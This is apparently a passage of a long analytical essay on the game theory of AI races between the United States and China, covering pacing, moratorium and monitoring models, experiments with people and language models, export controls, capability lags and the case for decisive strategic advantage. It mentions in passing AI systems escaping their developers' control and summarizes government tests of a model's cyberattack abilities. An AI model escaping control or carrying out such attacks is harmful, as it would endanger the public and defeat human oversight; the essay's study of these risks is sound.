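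A country that accelerates alone raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − x) × (A − B), before subtracting the cost, c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if winning is worth 10 (A), losing is worth 2 (B) and the cautious country has a 25% chance of winning (x), the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when c is below 2.

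In this model, however, caution is never the best response to both of the rival's options, no matter how large c is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full loss, so the other might as well accelerate too. The matrix above gives a different result when c is above 3 because the second country to accelerate adds a further loss. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that one country's acceleration causes the full loss among those that could change their results.

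*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, similarly assumes that only the first superintelligence matters and that nobody can recover if its makers lose control of it. If both countries pause, each gets a payoff of zero. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of disaster reaches W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad the disaster is. This threshold is 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

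This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because the border between the two games depends on what a country would do if it knew its rival was pausing, and a country can't lose to a rival that is pausing. But a country that dreads losing will want much stronger proof that its rival is pausing.

The post is a reply to people who think restraint is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but that with AGI, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that fell behind would have no way to retaliate, so in Ash's view deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. By the post's formula, 50% is the right threshold only if doom is no worse than winning is good. A commenter replied that this could be true for an individual leader, who may see superintelligence as a chance to avoid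 dying of old age.

Ash's point about retaliation still holds after the correction, because it makes trusting a rival more dangerous even in a stag hunt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, similarly expects any arms control agreement to be "extremely unstable" because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner would gain a decisive lead. Losing is much less frightening if the winner can't use AI to dominate everyone else. In the matrix, this would mean a smaller prize for rushing alone and a milder penalty for being left behind. If the 5 becomes a 4 and the −1 becomes a 1, for example, caution is the better choice whenever c exceeds 1, whatever the rival does.

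These models mostly treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one country be ahead and finds a possible outcome it calls subversion. The leader pauses because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Neither a symmetric prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt can describe this outcome.

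### Perhaps they just want to race

Oye passes on the advice, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". Two countries may be racing because their governments think that the danger is slight and that the benefits of AI are worth having soon, even if the rival gets them too, rather than because they are trapped in a dilemma.

An outsider can't tell a deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma by watching, because both countries rush in either case. But in a prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a deadlock, both would accept a deal they could enforce. A government that rejects such a deal might be in a deadlock, although it might also fear what inspectors would learn.

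The kind of game also depends on the time horizon. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is a deadlock, where each player gets 2 points if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. But unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. If that risk can exceed about 13%, two players who are always unsafe do worse over the whole game than two who are always safe.

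People can also agree on the facts of a situation but disagree about which game describes it. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which of six standard games could describe each of 604 AI risks involving several actors. On average, the model selected about three of the six. They had told it to be inclusive, so that figure is probably high. Still, a brief account of two countries racing toward AGI doesn't show how much each would give up to avoid a disaster, so more than one game could fit.

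### How much do relative gains matter?

So far, the countries in the matrix have cared only about their own payoffs. To bring the rivalry back in, subtract k times the rival's reward from each country's own, and then subtract the disaster losses separately, since few governments would take comfort in a catastrophe because it also hit the neighbors. The borders between the games move:

| Weight on the rival's reward | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Caution always better |
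|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | c below 2 | c from 2 to 3 | c above 3 |
| k = 0.5 | c below 4 | c from 4 to 4.5 | c above 4.5 |
| k = 1 | c below 6 | never | c above 6 |

Rivalry makes restraint harder, as realists in international relations would expect. At k = 1, the danger has to be three times as large as at k = 0 before the prisoner's dilemma ends. Even two countries that care only about the gap in rewards should be cautious if the shared danger is large enough.

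Joseph Grieco, one of those realists, wrote a state's utility in the 1980s as V − g × (W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and g (Grieco's k) is its sensitivity to the gap. When two such states deal with each other, their utilities add up to V + W, because the two gap terms cancel. So even under this formula, which many people would associate with a zero-sum view, the game is zero-sum only if the total gains are fixed.

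Grieco was concerned with agreements that benefit one partner more than the other, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock. Suppose that mutual caution is worth only 3 to country 1 but 6 to country 2, because country 2 is behind and uses the time to catch up. At k = 0.5, country 1 scores mutual caution at 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual rushing at 2 − 1 = 1, minus disaster losses of 2c, so it prefers to keep racing if c is below 0.5. An American official who opposes a pause because China would use it to close the gap reasons in much the same way.

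*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, argues that any good worth fighting over is divisible, so all gains from bargaining over it are relative. If two states are dividing a dollar, one can't get more without the other getting less. This is true of the division, but the states may not have a dollar to divide unless they make a deal. The chip sale created 30 in value whatever the price was. Similarly, two countries that agreed to be careful with AI would have to fight over the terms, but both could still be better off than without an agreement.

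In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal defends the result that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. If A gains 10 from a deal and B gains 20, A loses ground to B but gains on every country outside the deal. Grieco objects that Snidal assumes away the realist case instead of answering it. Even if Snidal is right, his result gives little reason for optimism about AI cooperation as long as the United States and China see only each other as serious rivals. They would have more reason to make deals if they worried more about other competitors.

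Robert Powell dropped the assumption that states care about relative gains for their own sake. In his 1991 model, states want only absolute gains, but one that gets ahead may be able to use its advantage to attack the other. Cooperation collapses when the losses from fighting are low enough to make an attack a real option, but becomes possible again when they are too high. Grieco calls the model constructive but thinks it leaves out other reasons for states to worry about a gap in gains.

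In Powell's model, applied to AI, how much a state worries about its rival's gains depends on nuclear deterrence. As long as the United States and China can destroy each other's cities, a lead in AI is hard to turn into a successful attack, and each can tolerate the other's gains. If a government came to believe that superintelligence could disarm its rival, it would have much more reason to worry about the gap between them. It would also face the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe, including an attack on its data centers before the system was ready.

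## When does self-interest lead rivals to slow down?

The matrices above give each country a single choice, but real developers can change speed at any time and watch their rivals, so a company that slows down can speed up again if nobody follows. Whether this prevents a race depends largely on how dangerous racing is and how soon each side notices what the other is doing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of AI races in which each team chooses its level of safety precautions once. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster. If two teams would find losing as bad as a disaster, and capability and precautions carry equal weight, the chance of disaster is 50% when no team knows any team's capability,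 including its own. It rises to 67% when every team knows every team's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When capabilities are unknown, having five teams instead of two raises the chance to 80%, and it falls to zero if two teams would find losing only half as bad as a disaster. These results depend on the assumption that teams can't react to each other, so no team can slow down in response to another slowing down.

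### Two firms and a safety threshold

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Later that month two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when profit-maximizing firms would do this without a government forcing them. Their model has four parts:

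1. **Speed.** At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so if time is in years, a year of racing adds one unit.
2. **Safety.** A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.
3. **Disaster.** There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The probability of disaster per year is called the hazard.
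4. **Profit.** Until then, each firm's profit is exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), where α is larger than β.

A firm's profit therefore rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together, so the game isn't zero-sum even without the disaster.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, they move at speed g, stay on the threshold, and their profits grow at g(α − β). Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate and exposes both firms to the hazard. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as much as joint racing when

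hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If the hazard grows as the firms get further above the threshold, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

For example, if α is 0.10, β is 0.06, g is 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at 0.05 a year, the condition is met when the hazard is at least 0.02, or roughly a 2% chance of disaster per year. Pacing forever is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02) = 33.3 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(0.01 + hazard) times that profit, which is also 33.3 at a hazard of 0.02 but falls to 16.7 at 0.05.

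A higher cutoff determines whether a race can persist once it has started. A firm that is slightly ahead, sits on the threshold, and expects its rival to race no matter what can avoid the hazard for a while by moving at speed g until the rival catches up. Slowing down reduces its growth by (1 − g)α; β drops out because the rival moves at full speed either way. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 0.05 in the example, the leader prefers to slow down, so racing at all times is no longer stable.

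| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 33.3 | Only racing |
| 0.02 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.03 | 25 | 33.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.05 | 16.7 | 33.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.08 | 11.1 | 33.3 | Only pacing |

Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, in which both prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case, with different numbers, in which a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival doesn't. The firm gains a short safe period but loses its lead, and the value of its future profits drops from 0.3448 to 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit. This 1.5% loss is enough to make the firm race.

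Fiercer competition for profits makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. If β rises from 0.06 to 0.09, the lower cutoff drops from 0.02 to 0.005, because a race in which both firms keep up with each other brings them hardly any extra profit. The firms therefore have less to lose by slowing down together as the contest gets closer to zero-sum. The upper cutoff stays at 0.05, so a race remains just as hard to get out of. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the opposite, that more enmity always adds danger. The results differ because one team takes the whole prize in the older model, while in the newer one nobody wins outright and a firm that falls behind loses some profit but stays in business. People who expect the first superintelligence to settle the contest will find the older assumption more realistic.

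Faster safety research lets firms advance faster without risk. It also lowers both cutoffs, because racing then has a smaller advantage over pacing. If g is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.008 and 0.02.

Firms that wait too long can lose the incentive to pace. Existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so firms far above the threshold have to live with the hazard until safety research catches up. At a hazard of 0.03 in the example, two firms that are level with each other will pause only if they are no more than about 3.2 years of racing above the threshold, a gap that safety research would need 6.4 years to close. If they are further above it, they prefer to race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

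Several assumptions make the result optimistic. Both firms know where the threshold is and agree on the hazard, whereas real developers disagree about both. A firm that puts the hazard at 1% will want to race even if its rival puts it at 6%. There are also only two firms, so no third company can take the customers they give up. One assumption has the opposite effect. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and if they also cared about the people it would harm, they would slow down at lower hazards.

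Self-interested firms can also restrain themselves too little to be safe. In the example, for hazards from 0.02 to just under 0.05, both firms could earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing forever. Each would accept the other's risky turn in order to have its own later.

### The role of transparency

So far, the firms have seen each other's progress immediately. In practice, companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A firm that secretly starts to race then gains a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone notices. Its rival then races too, but the cheater keeps its lead and the extra profit from it until a disaster happens.

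Whether cheating pays depends on the lag and the hazard. With the numbers above, their formula gives these limits on the lag:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which joint pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | None |
| 0.021 | 1.1 years |
| 0.025 | 5.6 years |
| 0.03 | 11.8 years |
| 0.05 or more | Any lag |

These lags look long because the example describes a slow industry, in which a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 10%. If every rate, including the hazard and the discount rate, were ten times higher, each lag would be ten times shorter. The limit of 1.1 years would become about six weeks, which is a plausible time for a company to keep a finished model to itself.

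A firm can therefore gain by showing its rivals what it has built, as long as they do the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could host outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, to track internal models before release. This would shorten the lag without making companies publish the models. It would not help if the hazard were below the lower cutoff, because both firms would prefer to race however much they knew.

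In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can't restart once they stop. When a firm stops, its technology stands still, but its rival keeps improving and the danger keeps growing until the rival finds out. If both firms could see a stop immediately, neither would go beyond a certain point, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, it is also stable for both to race forever, which makes disaster certain.

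In one version of the model, each firm can suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both stable. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, a modest increase in transparency can make things worse, even though a larger one helps. When news is slow, both firms run up more risk while they wait for proof that the other has stopped, so a firm may prefer to stop without proof. Somewhat faster news reduces the risk of waiting. Each firm then wants the other to stop first, and the outcome in which both stop early can disappear. That outcome returns when news is fast enough that a firm can stop and count on its rival to respond quickly. A partly effective inspection system could therefore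 be worse than none, though only for firms in this middle range of trust.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information is harmful because the leader learns how close its rival is before a choice that neither can revise. In the newer models, companies get information during the race, while they can still respond. A company might hurry if a leaked test score shows that a rival is two weeks behind, but it might slow down if it gets a credible report that the rival has stopped training.

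### When would a state accept a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues study states instead of firms, and a moratorium on superintelligence instead of a slower pace. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A state that pauses is slower but completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, losing is worth 0. The harm from losing control, C, is on the same scale, so C = 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good.

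If two states are equal and one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), while a joint pause is worth 0.5. When C is above about 1.6, the joint pause is worth more, so a state will pause if it expects its rival to pause. When C is above about 8.9, it will pause even if its rival races.

The thresholds depend on how much winning matters, on how far speed improves the odds, and on who is ahead:

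| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Equal states, the loser keeps 30% of the benefit | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Equal states, speed improves the odds only to 68% | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning an even race | At any C | C above 1.4 |
| The state behind that leader | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

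The last two rows explain the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the trailing state does, and the trailing state races. A moratorium would then require the trailing state to fear losing control much more than the leader does. By contrast, two equal states with a C of 3 would both pause if each expected the other to.

The model understates the drawbacks of a pause. In it, when both states pause, one of them still wins superintelligence safely and loses nothing from the delay. The moratorium that many researchers called for in October 2025 would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Nobody knows how long that would take. A government that wants the medical and economic benefits soon would need a higher C than the table gives to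 prefer a pause.

The 15% figure is also a judgement, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the harm from losing control as large, and point to opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This shows growing concern, but not whether any government puts C above 1.6 or would act on that belief.

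Because each state chooses only once, the model can't represent a state that agrees to pause and then cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds this problem. Two countries that hold back together gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs, and can spend part of that gain on monitoring each other. They need enough monitoring to deter a secret advance, and the amount required grows over time. Once monitoring costs either country more than that country gains from the agreement, voluntary restraint breaks down. Cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating, and joint safety research under the agreement can all delay the breakdown. Countries with similar capabilities have less time from the start. The agreement also works only if the threat to restart development is credible.

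In the same model, a leader has some room to pause alone, though it is limited. A follower can copy much of what the leader has already done, but copying slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests.

### What people do in a simulated race

These models assume that players work out their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested what people do. Its single-round game was the example of a deadlock given earlier. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. Each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the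 last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. A player who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at either level of risk, and their attitudes to risk did not predict what they chose.

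The rate was higher, at 64%, in the group with a maximum risk of 10%. But the experimenters added that group after seeing the first results, and a much larger share of its participants came from South Africa. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for demographics and risk attitudes.

They then looked for other patterns, the clearest of which was that players responded to each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after a rival's Unsafe move. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both had played Safe in the previous round, but this barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival played Safe, the estimated effect of being behind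 was slightly in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm the findings.

The experiment can't test the main idea in Fudenberg and Koh's work, that firms hold back because a disaster would hurt both of them. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the winner, and the loser keeps what they earned. The players also had very little at stake, couldn't talk or make agreements, and had no voters, generals or shareholders to answer to, so their choices are a weak basis for predicting how two governments would behave.

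In the range of hazards where racing and pacing are both stable, restraint works only if players respond to what the other side does. People in the experiment seem to do this without being told to, but it can work against them because one Unsafe move makes another more likely.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The models had no strategy in common, and their choices depended heavily on the prompt. Among the models assigned a range of attitudes to risk, the rate of Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest attitude than under the most cautious.

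Some models may not have followed the game. When Pham and colleagues quizzed another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race. A researcher who wants to use language models as stand-ins for rival companies or governments would first have to check that the models can track how each move changes the race.

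## What can one country gain in AI at another's expense?

In AI, the United States and China compete for chips, skilled people, customers, knowledge and military power, rather than for a single prize as in the games in the last two sections. These five differ a lot in how rivalrous they are, meaning how much one country's use reduces what is left for the other.

When one country gets more advanced chips, fewer are left for others in the short run, because new chip factories take years to build. A large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status, as Rendall and colleagues note, already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China in 2025. The supply of chips can grow over several years, and Chinese orders help to pay for that. The machines that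 print chips matter more than any single batch of chips because each machine keeps producing for years.

Skilled people can work in only one place at a time. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had studied in China as undergraduates. If the United States drove these researchers away, it would lose their work, and China would probably gain both their work and what they had learned in American labs.

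Market shares add up to 100%, so one company can gain share only if others lose it. But the amount of money in the industry isn't fixed. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, gives a newer American figure of $285.9 billion. Consumers in the two countries also mostly use different products. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a comparison on a Chinese business site, puts ChatGPT far ahead worldwide and ByteDance's Doubao first within China, with 155 million weekly users.

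When an American developer loses a sale, an American customer may save money. Axios reported that Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking while costing 40% less. US technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, according to Gul, but companies that buy AI services got a cheaper supplier.

Published knowledge isn't rivalrous. China produces 41% of the top AI papers in the Stanford index, and an American engineer can read them without taking anything from a Chinese one. The same is true of published models. Chinese open-weight models made up about 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Huxiu. But a country that publishes popular models gains influence, and Huxiu lists the hidden use of Chinese models in products sold worldwide as a sign to watch. Ó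 hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that Chinese releases have already affected what American companies, including OpenAI, decide to publish.

Governments can make knowledge more rivalrous by keeping researchers apart. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and the international network of government AI safety institutes doesn't include Chinese institutions.

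Each country is better off if the other has safety methods too. A technique that stops a Chinese model from escaping its developers' control protects Americans as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind in safety. The United States would therefore gain if Z.ai copied American safety methods. The main exception is methods that make a model more obedient, because they also make it more useful to an army.

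Military advantage comes closest to being zero-sum. If one country can break into the other's networks, the first gains roughly what the second loses. The United States was still clearly ahead here in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

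- **Exploiting known flaws.** The testers gave each model 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run any code they liked on the target in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did.
- **Attacking a company network.** The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

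American and Chinese interests overlap a little even in finding software flaws. People in both countries use Chrome, so if an American model finds a flaw and Google fixes it, Chinese users are safer too. If an intelligence agency keeps the flaw secret instead, only one side benefits.

### How long does a lead last?

The usual evidence that leads are short comes from test scores. Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The top American model's lead over the best Chinese one there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The 2026 AI Index puts the gap at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) describes a different measure, used by analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence. On that measure, the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US*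 (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, but it appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper.

Such percentages depend heavily on the test. If every model gets nearly full marks, the gap will be small even if the models differ greatly. Kimi K3 came first on a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5. But The Decoder also reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

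A lag in months is easier to interpret. Researchers measure it by finding the American model that a Chinese model roughly equals and counting the months between the two releases. CAISI, AISI and the research group Epoch AI have all made such estimates. Some of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. This is a fair substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, since the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a rougher estimate in *On Kimi K3*, as does Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

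| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Best open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 and the closed frontier (Mowshowitz) | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
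| Chinese models and their competitors (Ahmed) | November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

On cyber tasks alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

The mathematics and cyber results don't support the claim that Kimi K3 closed the gap. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who expected the model to narrow the gap to weeks, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Huxiu's comparison, from a month before Kimi K3, found that Chinese models had nearly caught up in ordinary Chinese conversation and in reading documents, but needed another one to two years for complex coding tasks that run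 for hours.

Public rankings probably make the trailing country look closer than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that uses 17 sets of tests, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public test questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions. The rankings also leave out models that companies haven't released. A few weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, Altman was in Washington describing the abilities of Astra, OpenAI's next family of models, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported.

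Followers catch up by reading published research, hiring people from the leading companies and benefiting from falling costs. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Mowshowitz considers Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled".

Abiri concludes that a burst of speed can't produce a lasting lead. That is right about any particular capability, which has tended to reach China about seven months later, but the American lead as a whole has lasted for years. According to Epoch AI, American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 through the end of 2025. A country can stay ahead by reaching each new capability seven months early, so Abiri's figures don't refute people who want to keep the United States ahead. The value of that lead depends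 on whether a government can do anything decisive in seven months.

### The case that the stakes are zero-sum

Some people expect advanced AI to give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI*, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines this as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". If they are right, the loser would keep only what the winner allowed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the dominance doctrine and breaks it into three steps.

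The first step is that AI takes over AI research. Human researchers then stop limiting the pace, and better models produce still better models. A lead of a few months could become much more valuable, as a simple example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the follower is always six months behind:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
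| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The follower never falls further behind in time, yet in the last row it is far less capable than the leader. Mowshowitz makes a milder version of this point about Kimi K3. He thinks it is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that "the months are denser now." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion (the first step at full speed).

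In the second step, the leader turns better AI into weapons. Proponents mention swarms of autonomous drones, missile defenses good enough to defeat a nuclear attack, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and robot factories that produce weapons in huge numbers. In the third, the leader uses or threatens force to shut down every other AI program, which makes its position permanent.

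In an essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended export controls partly on the grounds that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage. He wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". If AI systems do the research, computing power determines how many of them a country can run, so a limit on chips matters more than it would for ordinary software. In July 2026 Amodei called for tighter controls on both chips and distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these controls because it sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones.

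Aschenbrenner also gives a reason for wanting a lead that has little to do with beating China. A country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety at the most dangerous moment, while a country with a rival close behind would risk being overtaken if it did so. If the leader used its lead this way, the follower might benefit too.

### Could the leader really dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* that overpowering a rival may take a large gap in AI capability, rather than crossing a threshold beyond which AI beats everything weaker, as proponents often imagine. An AI at level 30 might overpower a country whose best AI is at level 15 but give little advantage over one whose best is at level 29. A leader would then have to gain a wide lead and keep it long enough to build weapons. Some scholars think military power will continue to depend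 largely on the number of drones and other weapons a country has, and robotics is progressing slowly. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

A country that is behind can also react by stealing the leader's model weights, which would close the gap immediately. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the best-equipped states. I find the possibility of theft less reassuring than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, because the rival would still need chips to run the stolen model. A country with ten times the computing power could run ten times as many copies of it. And if models improved every month, the rival would have to keep stealing new weights. The rival could also sabotage or attack the leader's data centers, a danger Katzke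 and Futerman raise too.

The leader also has to stay in control of its own AI. An intelligence explosion would make that harder, because people would have very little time to study each new system before the next one replaced it. If they lost control, no country would have a decisive advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of these points is conclusive. In an old pitch deck quoted in *The three main doctrines*, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." So far it doesn't look that way, since Kimi K3 arrived within months of the frontier. But the prediction is about what happens once AI speeds up AI research, and that has only begun. Even a small chance of domination by a rival would justify a government in taking some precautions, though not every precaution, because racing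 has risks of its own.

### What have export controls achieved?

American companies have lost sales, and in May 2025 Nvidia expected new restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter. The loss doesn't seem to have damaged research. A study of 30 semiconductor companies, which Abiri cites, found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The AI boom could explain much of that increase, so the study is better evidence that the controls did no great harm to research than that they helped it.

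Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power through the cloud, developed their own hardware and learned to use fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its early-2025 model for about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for similar American models, although the total cost of developing it was probably much higher. Abiri takes this as evidence that clever algorithms can overcome hardware limits, but DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips, so its success doesn't show what a developer can do without American hardware. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which was trained entirely on Chinese chips, is a better example of that.

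Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls. A seven-month lag is small for a country with a tenth of the computing power, which suggests that controls can't keep a determined country far from the frontier. They may still account for part of the lag. In late November 2026 Ahmed named export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, along with a crackdown on distillation and the state of their own chips and software. A chip shortage may limit running models more than training them. A company can train one good model on a limited supply and still lack the processors to serve a billion users or run thousands of AI researchers. In that case the controls would have little effect on test scores but a large effect on the outcomes that the dominance doctrine predicts.

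Some American experts think the controls have also made it harder to work with China on AI governance, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. Foreign Affairs warns of a spiral in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Washington has loosened the controls several times, including for the H200 chips described earlier, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

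### Is China racing?

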